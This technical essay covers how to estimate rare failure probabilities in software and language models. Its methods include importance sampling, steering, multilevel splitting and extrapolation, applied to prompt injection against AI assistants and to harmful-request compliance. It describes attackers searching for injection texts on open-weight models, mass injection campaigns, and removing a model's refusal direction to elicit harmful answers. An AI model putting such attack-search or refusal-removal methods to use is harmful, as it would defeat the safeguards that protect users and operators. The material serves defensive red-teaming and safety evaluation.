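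Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider the target reasonable. If it were met, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of ever experiencing the failure. But they argue that nobody can show in advance that complex software meets the target. An assessor with no prior belief about the software would need to see it run for a billion hours without a failure to give it even odds of running for another billion without one.

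Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA in 1993. They consider a system that fails with probability 10^-9 on a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

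Butler and Finelli also examine the shortcut of fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. A developer who repeatedly patches an assistant against injections will run into the same problem, because the remaining weaknesses are the ones that tests rarely find.

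The other shortcut is redundancy. Suppose three separately written programs vote on every output, and each fails on one input in a million. If they fail independently, the probability that at least two fail on the same input is about 3 × 10^-12. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs, and found far more joint failures than it predicts. Measuring the rate of joint failures directly would take as long as testing a single ultra-reliable program.

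This objection applies equally to an assistant with a filter in front of it. If the filter and the model each miss one attack in a million, their combined miss rate is 10^-12 only if their misses are independent. The misses may well be correlated, since an unusual text can confuse both, and an attacker can search for such a text.

Littlewood and Strigini conclude that adding a good track record to a long test without failures raises confidence only a little. They calculate that if a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, an assessor who started with no opinion should give the next project only a 92% chance of success.

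These arguments depend partly on how long a trial takes. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a month in use, but can process ten a second in testing, could be tested to the aviation standard in 16 days. Injection tests can also run much faster than attacks arrive in use, and a team can run them in parallel. This makes it conceivable to establish a bound of 10^-9 per attack, though it would cost $30 million. But if an assistant reads 1,000 injected texts an hour, a target of 10^-9 per hour requires 10^-12 per text, which is close to 2^-40.

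In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument after 20 years and still thought it was right, although cheaper computers had made very large simulated tests possible. They write that the main doubts in such tests shift to whether the test environment is realistic and whether the program that checks the results can be trusted. The limit on what testing can show depends on the system and the tester's budget, and they deny having set a universal limit, such as 10^-4.

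Regulators do not require a statistical demonstration. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible or impractical, and lets manufacturers rely on systematic checks of the requirements, the design and its implementation. It also forbids designs in which a single failure can be catastrophic. Littlewood and Strigini object that such good practice does not establish that a system has reached 10^-9. The comparison with aviation is also too favorable to AI systems in one respect, because the FAA's guidance counts gusts and bird strikes as outside events but excludes sabotage.

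### Whether 2^-128 is the right target

A developer can derive a target probability from the number of attacks and the number of successes it would tolerate. Suppose assistants around the world read ten billion injected texts a day for ten years, or 3.65 × 10^13 texts. The expected number of successes is about 33 at p = 2^-40, about one at 2^-45, and about two in a million at 2^-64. Lowering p from 2^-64 to 2^-128 would bring no practical benefit.

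A live system can also limit and detect attempts. A four-digit bank-card PIN is a very weak secret, since one guess succeeds with probability 1/10,000. But if the card locks after three wrong guesses, a thief will guess the PIN only 0.03% of the time. An assistant's operator can similarly limit how many messages the assistant reads from one sender, or suspend it after a suspicious instruction. An intercepted encrypted message has no such protection, because its owner never learns about the attacker's guesses.

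The tolerable probability also depends on the damage. The FAA allows minor failures to be about a million times as frequent as catastrophic ones. Similarly, we can tolerate a higher probability of an unwanted recommendation for rye bread than of the theft of a month of email.

However, injected text is much easier to copy than a bank card is to steal. Suppose an attacker sends three texts to each of 100 million inboxes, and each text has a 1/10,000 chance of success, the same as a guess at a PIN. The expected number of successes is 30,000, and a limit per inbox does not stop the attack because no inbox receives more than three texts. The attacker can send them all within an hour, perhaps before anyone notices the first success, and the operator cannot recall leaked data.

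Bank cards also have different PINs, so guessing one does not help a thief with the next, whereas many assistants run on the same model, so a text that works on one will often work on others. Attackers can search for such a text on their own accounts, or on their own copy of a model whose weights are public. The target's operator then sees none of the failed attempts, so the target lacks much of the protection that a PIN has.

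This is a good argument against accepting a success probability of one in 10,000 for an assistant that can leak data, but it is a weak argument for demanding 2^-128, because rehearsals also cost attackers money. At one cent per attempt, an attacker with $1 million can make 100 million attempts. If every text the attacker could write had an independent 2^-40 chance of working, the chance of finding one that works would be about 0.009%. A cipher needs a smaller success probability in large part because guessing a key is far cheaper than running a large model.

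For prompt injection, the range of attackers that a cryptographic bound covers matters more than how small the bound is. A bound of 2^-40 that held for every attacker within a stated budget would be enough for almost any use, whereas a bound of 2^-128 on the average over a fixed list of attacks would give little assurance against an attacker who writes a new one.

Engineers can also require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini report that guidelines for the British nuclear industry never allowed claims of a failure probability below 10^-4 per demand for safety-critical software, so the remaining protection had to come from separate mechanisms. For an assistant, showing 10^-4 for a stated mix of attacks takes 30,000 independent trials in which no attack succeeds. The separate mechanism could be ordinary code that disables the assistant's sending tools while it reads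 outside text.

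## Importance sampling: making rare failures common and correcting for it

Plain sampling needs about three billion trials without a successful attack to bound p at 10^-9, because nearly every attack it draws fails. Importance sampling instead draws from a different distribution, called the proposal, that makes successful attacks common, and then weights each result to correct for the change. A few hundred weighted trials can sometimes replace hundreds of millions of plain ones. But if the proposal misses one of the ways an attack can succeed, the estimate will be too low, and the error may not be visible in the data.

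### The identity behind the method

Let y be one possible outcome of a trial, such as the text a model writes after reading an injection. P(y) is the probability of that outcome in the system under test, and Q(y) is its probability under the proposal. J(y) is the judge's verdict, 1 or 0. The probability we want is a sum over all outcomes:

p = Σ P(y) × J(y).

Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(y) leaves the sum unchanged:

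p = Σ Q(y) × [P(y)/Q(y)] × J(y).

The second sum is an average over outcomes drawn from Q. A tester can therefore draw n outcomes from Q, give each the weight w(y) = P(y)/Q(y), add up the weights of the successes and divide by n. This estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions, as long as Q gives nonzero probability to every success that is possible under P.

Attackers of the invented assistant from the opening section send 90% plain commands, 9.9% forged notices and 0.1% tailored texts. Estimating q(D) with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 870,000 trials drawn from this mix. If the tester instead draws the three kinds of attack equally often, a success with a plain command has weight 0.9/(1/3) = 2.7, one with a forged notice 0.297 and one with a tailored text 0.003. The same accuracy then takes about 43,500 trials, one-twentieth as many. If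 the tester doesn't know that tailored texts exist and draws only the other two kinds, the estimate settles near 0.000011, a tenth of the true value, however many trials the tester runs.

### What makes a good proposal

The relative error of the estimate is its standard error divided by p. Its square is

(1/n) × [Σ P(y)² × J(y)/Q(y) / p² − 1].

With Q = P this becomes (1 − p)/(np), so plain sampling needs about 100/p trials for a relative error of 10%.

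The best possible proposal is Q(y) = P(y) × J(y)/p, the original distribution restricted to successes. Every draw from it is a success with weight exactly p, so a single draw would give the answer. Testers can't use this proposal directly, because the formula contains the unknown p and drawing from it requires knowing where all the successes are, but they can try to approximate it.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the error into two parts. Let h be the share of draws from the proposal that are successes. Let d measure how unevenly the proposal covers them: take the ratio of each success's probability under the ideal proposal to its probability among the actual proposal's successes, subtract 1, square the result and average over the proposal's successes. The squared relative error is then

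[(1 − h) + d]/(hn).

A good proposal needs a small d as well as a high h. If it concentrates on one reliable way to break the model, nearly every draw may succeed, but d will be very large if the model usually breaks in other ways.

Testers can't compute d without knowing all the successes, so they look at the weights in their sample. The usual diagnostic is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², here summed over the sampled successes. It equals the number of successes if all weights are equal and falls towards 1 if a single weight dominates. With enough draws, the effective sample size divided by the number of successes approaches 1/(1 + d).

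### A worked example and how it fails

Let Z follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and count any value above 5 as a success. The probability of success is 2.9 × 10^-7, so estimating it with a relative error of 10% takes about 3.5 × 10^8 plain draws.

For the proposal, take the same bell curve centred at 5. Dividing one curve by the other gives the weight

w(y) = e^(12.5 − 5y),

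which is 3.7 × 10^-6 at y = 5 and 2.5 × 10^-8 at y = 6. Half the draws are successes, so h = 0.5, and d works out at 2.34. The squared relative error is (0.5 + 2.34)/(0.5n) = 5.68/n, which reaches 10% squared at about 570 draws. The proposal has reduced the work by a factor of about 600,000.

If values below −5 also count as successes, the true probability doubles by symmetry to 5.7 × 10^-7. But a draw from a bell curve centred at 5 falls below −5 with probability 7.6 × 10^-24, so a tester with 570 draws will almost certainly see no successes of this second kind.

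| | Z above 5 | Z above 5 or below −5 |
|---|---|---|
| True probability | 2.9 × 10^-7 | 5.7 × 10^-7 |
| Typical estimate from 570 draws | 2.9 × 10^-7 | 2.9 × 10^-7 |
| Relative error computed from the draws | 10% | 10% |
| Effective sample size of the roughly 285 successes | about 85 | about 85 |
| Draws needed for a true relative error of 10% | 570 | 1.1 × 10^25 |

The tester gets half the true value with a small error bar, and every diagnostic is the same as in the problem where the method worked. The estimate is still mathematically unbiased, because about one repetition in 2 × 10^20 would include a draw below −5, whose weight is so large that the estimated "probability" would exceed 30 trillion. These rare results bring the average up to the true value, while all the other repetitions give estimates that are too low. Yang and colleagues give the same warning about language models, noting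 that the effective sample size can remain high while d is arbitrarily large, because the missing successes contribute no weights.

A tester who knows about the second tail can fix the estimate by drawing half the sample from a curve centred at 5 and half from one centred at −5, with weights computed from the mixture. This again takes about 570 draws. A tester who only suspects that something is missing can draw a tenth of the sample from the original distribution. No weight can then exceed 10, so the variance is at most ten times that of plain sampling. This limits the error in a very long run, but 57 plain draws out of 570 would still not be enough to find the second tail.

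An assistant might similarly be hijacked in two unrelated ways, such as by a forged system notice and by an instruction in another language. A proposal distribution built from successful forged notices may produce hundreds of hijackings with well-behaved importance weights, yet never sample an instruction in another language.

### Making rare inputs common

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, applied importance sampling to a model's input. They used three small transformers (the standard architecture of language models) with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random strings of tokens, which are words or parts of words, drawn from eight distributions, including one of English words, one of hexadecimal characters and one of fragments of Python code. In each case the event was that the model's top choice for the next token was one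 particular target, so all the randomness was in the input. In the terms used so far, they estimated a q(D) for which D has an exact formula.

The reference probabilities came from running 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs for each model and distribution. The test then used up to 256 targets with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5, and each method was allowed roughly 2^16 (65,536) model calls. With so few calls, plain sampling almost always produces no instances of a target.

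Wu and Hilton's first sampler picks input tokens more often if they raise the model's score for the target. It treats each position separately and estimates each token's effect from the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with the input. The second sampler takes a random walk through complete inputs, replacing one token at a time and favouring inputs with a high target score, so it can exploit combinations of tokens. Wu and Hilton adapted its steps from a jailbreak-finding method. They point out that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampler if the tester can compute the weights.

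They also tested activation extrapolation, which works without finding any successes. The better of two versions runs the model on 65,536 random inputs and records its last internal activations, the list of numbers from which it computes its scores. It splits each list into two uncorrelated parts and treats the parts as independent. Pairing every first part with every second part then gives 4.3 billion artificial activations, and the estimate is the share of these that would make the model choose the target. The simpler version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

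The table converts Wu and Hilton's mean squared errors, which are on a logarithmic scale, into typical factors of error. A factor of 5 means that the estimate is typically five times too high or too low.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same constant for every target | 12.7 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
| Bell curve | 11.1 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Recombined activations | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
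| Token-by-token sampler | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Random-walk sampler | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Both samplers beat both forms of extrapolation on average, and the random walk is the only method that did not get worse as the models grew. Wu and Hilton suggest this is because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. Still, being wrong by a factor of five is only a modest improvement on guessing one constant, which is wrong by a factor of 14. The figures also somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in practice, because Wu and Hilton fitted a correction curve to each method's outputs before scoring it, using the known probabilities of the other targets. A tester with a real rare event would not have those probabilities.

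The independence assumption limits the method that recombines activations. When Wu and Hilton gave it many more samples, it improved for a while and then levelled off, still less accurate than importance sampling. They remain interested in it because importance sampling has to find successes, and some successes are infeasible to find. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit number. Nobody can find an input that produces a given hash, so an importance sampler would return zero. Treating the hash as random gives an estimate of about 2^-256.

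*Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of its own work, describes what such a method might eventually do. A tester would choose an input distribution wide enough to give some probability to anything the model could meet in use, and then estimate the chance of a catastrophic output. For prompt injection, this would cover attacks that nobody has thought of, but the probabilities would be minute. If a tester draws 20 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, the probability of drawing any particular text is about 10^-94. Many variants of an attack may work, which would raise the total probability, but the experiments went no lower than 10^-9.

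### Making rare outputs common

The other approach keeps the input fixed and changes the model. The proposal is an altered copy of the model that produces the unwanted output more often, and each text is weighted by the original model's probability of generating it divided by the copy's. This estimates an elicitation probability, p(a, s).

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling on the repeatedly sampled harmful requests from the opening section. They compared a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, took the average difference as a direction associated with refusing, and partly removed that direction while the model wrote its answer. This steering made the model comply more readily. To stay close to the original model, they blended the steered and original models' probabilities at every token and switched back to the original after a set number of tokens. They chose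 the steering strength, the blend and the switching point with an automatic search over a tenth of the requests.

A sample's weight is the product of its tokens' weights. If the original model supplies a tenth of the blend, each token's weight is at most 10, but the product over 100 tokens could in theory reach 10^100. Switching back to the original model stops this growth because every later token has a weight of exactly 1.

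Across five models of up to about 14 billion parameters, the weighted estimates matched those from 10,000 plain samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For probabilities near 10^-4, 500 samples were enough. The method also worked for estimating how often answers to harmless questions contained flattery or invented facts, and it helped most where these were rare.

The evidence is weaker at the low end of this range. One success in 10,000 plain samples gives a 95% interval from about 2.5 × 10^-6 to 5.6 × 10^-4, so a reference value of 10^-4 can be far off. Angell and colleagues also left out requests that had no successes in the plain samples. A request with p = 10^-5 has about a 10% chance of staying in the comparison, and if it does, its reference value is at least ten times too high.

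The method produces estimates below 10^-4, but nothing in the experiment checks them. For one request about demeaning people because of their gender, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was 5 × 10^-12. Another model generated 25 rewordings of the request, none meant as an attack, and the highest estimate among them was 0.0015. The original wording may really be 300 million times safer, or the steered model may rarely write the kind of harmful answer that Phi-4 would give to it, making the estimate too low. Angell and colleagues drew plain samples for the rewordings with the highest estimates, and harmful answers appeared sooner, as predicted. This check can show that an estimate is too high, but not that one is too low.

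### Training a proposal

Steering needs examples of the unwanted behaviour, which may be unavailable if it is very rare. Yang and colleagues instead train the copy's weights. Their training goal rewards a smooth score, such as the average log-probability of a target word, that gives a signal before the event ever occurs. It also penalises departures from the original model's next-token probabilities. A program raises the penalty when the effective sample size gets too small and lowers it when there is room for more amplification. When the penalty was too weak, the copy concentrated on a few ways of producing the event and the estimates were far too low.

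Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events with two models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). In most of these events, a particular token appears somewhere in a continuation of 10, 30 or 50 tokens. To get an accurate reference value for such an event, they sampled plain continuations and, for each one, added up the probability that the model gave to the target at every position until its first appearance. The expected value of this sum is exactly the event's probability, and every continuation contributes to the estimate even if the target never appears. About a million continuations gave an estimate of 1.08 × 10^-9 for the rarest Gemma-2 event, with a standard error of 1.3%. Counting appearances would have taken about 10^11 continuations for a standard error of 10%.

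For GPT-2 continuations of 50 tokens with probabilities between 10^-8 and 10^-7, getting 95% of repeated estimates within a factor of ten of the reference value took about 1,100 weighted samples or 92 million plain ones. With training included, the method was over 800 times more efficient at each length and required accuracy plotted for this range. The estimates are rough, though. With 128 samples, 95% of estimates for GPT-2 events with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-7 were within a factor of about 15.

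Training takes a fixed amount of compute, so the method saves compute overall only when the event is rare. The next table shows this for events in which three given words appear in a given order within ten tokens.

| Event probability | Plain samples | Weighted samples | Overall saving, training included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 × 10^-3 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 times |
| 1.0 × 10^-4 | 28,999 | 256 | 0.42 times |
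| 3.0 × 10^-5 | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 times |
| 5.8 × 10^-6 | 521,040 | 512 | 7.6 times |
| 1.3 × 10^-6 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 times |

When the three words could come in any order, the largest overall saving was 11-fold, because the copy had to cover several orderings. A hijacking can succeed in far more ways than that.

The silent failure also occurs in real models. Yang and colleagues trained a copy of a model to produce the word "connect", then used it to estimate the probability of events that other words could also satisfy. The error grew as they added alternatives, as with the second tail of the bell curve. The experiment was small and used a single copy, but theory predicts the same trend.

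Mean squared relative error can make a poor estimator of small probabilities look good. For a GPT-2 token with a probability near 10^-10, the estimates were the worst in the comparison, widely scattered and mostly too low, yet by this measure they showed the largest improvement over plain sampling. An estimate of zero has a squared relative error of only 1, while an estimate ten times too high has one of 81. Plain sampling with 128 trials has an expected squared relative error of about 78 million at this probability, because it hugely overestimates the probability in the rare cases where a success occurs. A method that always answered zero would therefore score about 78 million times better than plain sampling. To avoid this, Yang and colleagues measure errors on a logarithmic scale, where an estimate of zero has infinite error.

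### Splitting a rare event into stages

Some rare events build up gradually. An assistant that leaks a mailbox might first mention the injected instruction, then open its email tool, then fill in the attacker's address and finally send the message. If each stage includes the ones after it, the probability of the whole is a product:

p = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1) × P(stage 3 | stage 2) × …

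Multilevel splitting estimates the factors one at a time. The tester starts many runs, keeps those that reach the first stage, makes several copies of each and continues every copy with fresh randomness. The copies that reach the second stage supply the starting points for the third, and so on. Suppose there are six stages, each with a conditional probability of one in ten, so that p is one in a million. With 1,000 runs per stage, each factor has a squared relative error of 0.009, and the product has a relative error of about 23%. Plain sampling would need about 18 million runs to reach the same error, compared with 6,000 for splitting.

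This assumes that the copies behave like independent runs. If all the runs at the last stage descend from one early run, the effective sample size is much smaller than the number of runs. The stages also have to mark real progress towards the event.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a related method from physics. The method starts with N partial answers, each with weight 1/N. At set points, the program sorts the answers into bins by how likely they seem to become harmful and redistributes the N places among the bins. Within each bin, it draws answers at random in proportion to their weights, so it may copy some and drop others. It then divides the bin's total weight equally among the answers drawn, and the original model continues writing them. The final estimate is the total weight of the answers that turned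 out harmful.

For example, suppose two of 100 partial answers look risky and the other 98 look harmless. If each bin gets 50 places, the two risky answers are copied until there are 50, each with a weight of 0.0004, and the 98 harmless-looking answers are reduced to 50, each with a weight of 0.0196. The tester can then continue the risky openings 25 times as often, and the weights still add up to 1.

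Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased no matter how the program chooses the bins. Because all the text comes from the original model, the tester can reuse the same sample if the definition of harm changes. But an unbiased estimate can still be too low in almost every test. If an attack succeeds by a route that looks harmless until the last moment, the program will give that route fewer places, and most tests will miss it.

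In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) sample from a series of distributions that move progressively towards the rare event. Each distribution multiplies the original probability of a text by an exponential factor that favours extreme values of some score, and each favours them more strongly than the last. To sample from a distribution, the program cuts the current text at a random point, has the model rewrite the rest, and accepts or rejects the new version according to its score. The researchers then use a formula from computational chemistry to combine the samples from all the distributions into one estimate for the original model.

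Dorman and colleagues studied how often an eight-million-parameter model that writes children's stories produces text that is very hard to read. Using about as many generated tokens as 4.2 million plain samples, the ladder reached probability densities orders of magnitude lower than plain sampling did. It also produced examples of these failures. Many were one syllable repeated dozens of times, to which the model nevertheless assigned quite high probability. In the far tail, doubling the length of the runs changed some estimates by nearly their full size, so they trust only the order of magnitude there.

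When Yang and colleagues tried the ladder on their own events, it estimated a probability of 6.2 × 10^-4 almost exactly and one of 1.1 × 10^-5 to within a factor of two. For three rarer events, with probabilities of 1.8 × 10^-6 and below, it produced no success in 128,000 texts. They warn that the random walks can miss an event entirely and still pass the standard check for having run long enough. Yang and colleagues are a rival team and didn't adjust the ladder to each event, so their comparison may understate what the method can do. But it shows that the search can fail to reach an event even when the score guides it in the right direction.

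### Access, long tasks and judges

Most of these methods require access to more than the model's answers. The trained copy requires the model's weights, steering requires access to its activations, and Wu and Hilton's samplers use gradients. Liu and colleagues sort partial answers by internal activations. Dorman and colleagues need only completions, because the model's probabilities cancel out of their formulas, but the interface must let the tester cut an answer short and have the model continue it. A developer can meet all these conditions for its own model, but an outside red team usually cannot.

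Long tasks are harder still because small differences between the models accumulate with each token. An agent's tools don't add to the problem in principle, because the probability of a tool's reply, given what the agent has done, is the same for both models and cancels from the weight. Suppose the logarithm of each token's weight varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the total is roughly normal, the effective sample size is about 8% of the sample after 1,000 tokens and about one part in 70 billion after 10,000. The continuations in Yang and colleagues' experiments had at most 50 tokens.

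A judge's false positives can also ruin a weighted estimate. Suppose p is 10^-7 and half of 1,000 draws from the proposal are real successes, with an average weight of 2 × 10^-7. The other draws are ordinary answers with an average weight of about 2. If the judge mistakes one of these for a success, the estimate rises by about 0.002, or 20,000 times the true value. This error is easy to spot because one recorded success supplies almost the whole estimate, and a person can read that answer.

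### What the estimate covers and how far anyone has checked it

Methods that vary only the output estimate the success probability of one fixed attack. If one injected text succeeds with probability 10^-9, that figure applies only to that text, and the 25 rewordings show how quickly it can change. To estimate q(D), a tester must also sample attacks and weight them, which requires knowing their probabilities under D. Wu and Hilton knew these because they defined D by a formula. For a public red-teaming competition, nobody knows the probability that a participant would write a given text, so a tester can't compute the weights. Whatever the proposal distribution, neither the estimate for a single text nor the estimate of q(D) gives r(B, s), the success probability of the best attacker within a budget.

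Verified results stop near 10^-9, or about 2^-30, which is about a thousand times larger than cryptographers' statistical target of 2^-40. At 10^-9, even Wu and Hilton's 4.3 billion inputs contain only about four successes, so the reference value has a relative error of about 50%. Yang and colleagues did better only because the probability that a token appears has a convenient formula. There is no such formula for the theft of a mailbox, and measuring a probability of 10^-9 to within 10% by plain sampling would take 100 billion trials, which would cost a billion dollars at one cent each.

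## Extrapolating from failures that can be observed

Importance sampling depends on a proposal distribution that covers every kind of failure. Extrapolation avoids the need for one. The tester measures the failure rate under conditions in which failures are frequent, fits a curve to the results, and follows the curve to conditions in which failures are too rare to count. (Wu and Hilton's activation extrapolation applied the same idea inside a single model.)

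The forecast is reliable only if the measured trend continues. Testers usually plot the logarithm of the failure rate and fit a straight line. This line overestimates the rate if the true curve bends downwards beyond the measurements, which is the safer mistake. If the curve flattens instead, the line underestimates the rate, and the error grows with distance from the measurements. Cryptographers extrapolated this way for the encryption scheme BIKE, from a failure rate of about 2^-28 to below 2^-128, and later work showed that the curve can flatten before it gets that low.

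### Forecasting the worst of many queries

When a red team tries 1,000 different attacks once each and all fail, the results look the same even though the attacks' elicitation probabilities differ. One attack may have a probability of 10^-8 and most of the others less than 10^-20. Jones and colleagues use the spacing between the highest of these probabilities to forecast what a larger set of attacks would contain.

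Their main target is the worst-query risk, the largest elicitation probability among n queries drawn from a distribution D. They approximate it by the value that one query in n exceeds. To forecast this value, they convert each elicitation probability p to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

with natural logarithms. A probability of 10^-10 has a score of −3.14, 0.01 has −1.53 and 0.5 has 0.37. The score rises with p and can take any value, so a line fitted to scores never forecasts a probability above 1.

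Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Jones and colleagues assume that for high scores

log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. Setting S(ψ) to 1/n gives ψ = (log n + b)/(−a), so the worst query's score rises by the same amount each time n grows tenfold. They estimate a and b by ordinary least squares from the ten highest scores in the test. With 1,000 queries, these ten cover roughly the range from the top 1% to the top 0.1%.

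For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^-10, and one in 1,000 has one above 10^-8. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds a constant to ψ, which multiplies log p by a constant, here 0.8. The forecast is therefore 10^-6.4 for 10,000 queries, 10^-5.1 for 100,000 and 10^-4.1 for a million. Small measurement errors grow as the forecast extends to more queries. If the value for one query in 1,000 had been 10^-7.5, about three times as high, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been eight times as high.

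### Why the scores might follow a line

The argument for a straight line comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest of many random draws. According to the Fisher-Tippett-Gnedenko theorem, the suitably rescaled maximum of many independent draws approaches one of only three types of distribution, under fairly general conditions. One of the three is the Gumbel distribution, which exceeds x with probability

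1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β)).

For large x this is close to e^(−(x − μ)/β), and its logarithm, −x/β + μ/β, is a straight line in x.

The theorem alone doesn't show that the Gumbel type applies. Jones and colleagues draw an analogy with language model training, where the log of average loss tends to fall linearly with the log of compute. The loss is −log p, and keeping the best of more queries resembles optimising for longer. This makes the Gumbel type plausible, but they present it only as an intuition.

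Even a Gumbel limit doesn't guarantee a straight line within the range that a tester can measure. The maximum of many draws from a normal distribution also approaches a Gumbel distribution, yet the logarithm of the normal tail keeps bending downwards. The rival method in the experiments assumes that the scores are normally distributed. Both methods are compatible with the theorem but give very different forecasts, so the straight line has to be justified with data.

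### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiment, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. Sampling answers to all of them would have taken a lot of compute, so Jones and colleagues instead computed the probability that the tested model would answer with one particular harmful sentence. This takes a single pass through the model and works even for probabilities near 10^-40. They then used 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for four models.

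The forecast was within one order of magnitude of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the rival method, which is a considerable advantage because low forecasts give false reassurance. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, against 2.4 for the rival. Most forecasts were therefore useful, but for the average to be 1.7, the 28% that missed by more than one order must have missed by at least 3.5 orders on average, a factor of about 3,000. Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within one order of magnitude.

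The line's forecasts were more often too high than too low, while the normal distribution's were more often too low. The true tail may bend downwards, but less than a normal tail does. In a further experiment on choosing between two red-teaming models, Jones and colleagues noticed that the line overestimated more in longer forecasts, which fits this explanation.

A model can word the same harmful information in many ways, so Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test that looked for a keyword instead of a specific sentence. They sampled 100 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku, or 500 per query if fewer than ten queries on a topic had produced the keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, though the probabilities were far larger and closer to the ones being forecast.

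A red team that samples one output for each of 1,000 attacks and sees no successes can't use the method on those results, because every estimated elicitation probability is zero, which has no finite score. The team needs either many outputs for each attack, with at least some successes, or access to the model's token probabilities. With token probabilities, it could compute the probability that the model writes the exact tool call an attacker wants. If the model reasons at length before it acts, however, this probability depends on the sampled reasoning, so one pass is not enough.

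The forecasts also assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution and that nobody adapts their attacks to the model. Jones and colleagues varied only the number of queries. They suggest recomputing the forecast during use, which would catch a gradual change in the queries but would help little against an attacker who arrives with a new technique.

They expect the method to extend to billions of queries because this takes only slightly more extrapolation on their plot. Their experiments reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating six orders of magnitude from fitted points that span only one.

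### Mixing a model with a less safe version

Jones and colleagues extrapolate across queries, while Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), keep the query fixed and extrapolate across models. Their method, Logit Path Extrapolation, needs a second version of the model in which the failure is common. They used Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and an altered copy without the internal direction associated with refusing.

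Before a language model picks a token, it computes a number for every possible token, the logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Pernice and Aranguri run both models on the same text and mix their logits:

mixed logit = α × original + (1 − α) × less safe version.

The mixture is the original model at α = 1 and the less safe copy at α = 0. It generates text one token at a time, adding each sampled token to the text before sampling the next. The logarithm of the rate at which the mixture complied with a harmful request was roughly linear in α wherever the rate was well below 1.

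The procedure starts at α = 0.95 and lowers α in steps of 0.05, with ten runs at each step, until the mixture complies at least half the time. It then raises α back towards the original model, with up to 100 runs per step, and stops at the first step where no run complies. Extending a line through the logarithms of the compliance rates below 50% gives the estimate at α = 1.

Suppose the mixture complies in 40 of 100 runs at α = 0.5 and in 4 of 100 at α = 0.6. The rate falls tenfold for each 0.1, so extending a straight line through these points on a log scale gives one in 250,000 at α = 1. But chance could easily have produced two or seven successes at α = 0.6 instead of four, and the estimate would then have been about one in 8 million or one in 15,000. More points reduce this uncertainty, but 100 runs per step can't measure rates much below 1%.

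Pernice and Aranguri tested Logit Path Extrapolation on harmful requests that Qwen 3 4B never complied with in 100 runs. They split these requests by whether the model complied at least once in 100,000 runs, then checked how well each method's estimates separated the two groups. They measured this as the chance that a random request the model had complied with got a higher estimate than a random one it had not. Logit Path Extrapolation did as well as plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer runs, and it beat importance sampling.

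This is a real saving for a team deciding which requests to test further. The ranking doesn't show that the estimated rates are accurate, because multiplying every estimate by 100 would leave it unchanged. The importance sampler in the comparison also sampled directly from the less safe copy, without the tuned blending that Angell and colleagues used to control their weights.

Pernice and Aranguri note that the line is an empirical finding and may not hold elsewhere. They also suggest applying the method to any test with a pass or fail result, including a whole automated red-teaming pipeline. For prompt injection, a developer could mix an assistant with an earlier version that had no training against injections and measure how often attacks succeed at different mixes of the two. Before extrapolating, the developer would have to check that those success rates also follow a line.

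### BIKE and the failures that leak a key

BIKE lets two parties agree on a secret key over an open network and is designed to withstand quantum computers. In the version for 128-bit security, the sender encodes a secret as a pattern of 134 errors among 24,646 bits. The receiver's private key is a set of parity checks, each testing whether a small group of bits has an even sum. The receiver's decoder flips the bits that appear in many violated checks, recomputes the checks and repeats until none is violated. Occasionally the decoder doesn't find the right pattern.

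Such a failure does little harm if the two parties use a key only once, but if the receiver keeps the key, an attacker can send many messages and note which fail. Which messages fail depends on the positions of the 1s in the private key, so the failures gradually reveal it. *On the Decoding Failure Rate of QC-MDPC Bit-Flipping Decoders* (Sendrier and Vasseur, 2018) reports that the first generation of decoders failed at rates between 10^-7 and 10^-10, which was enough for Guo, Johansson and Stankovski to recover keys.

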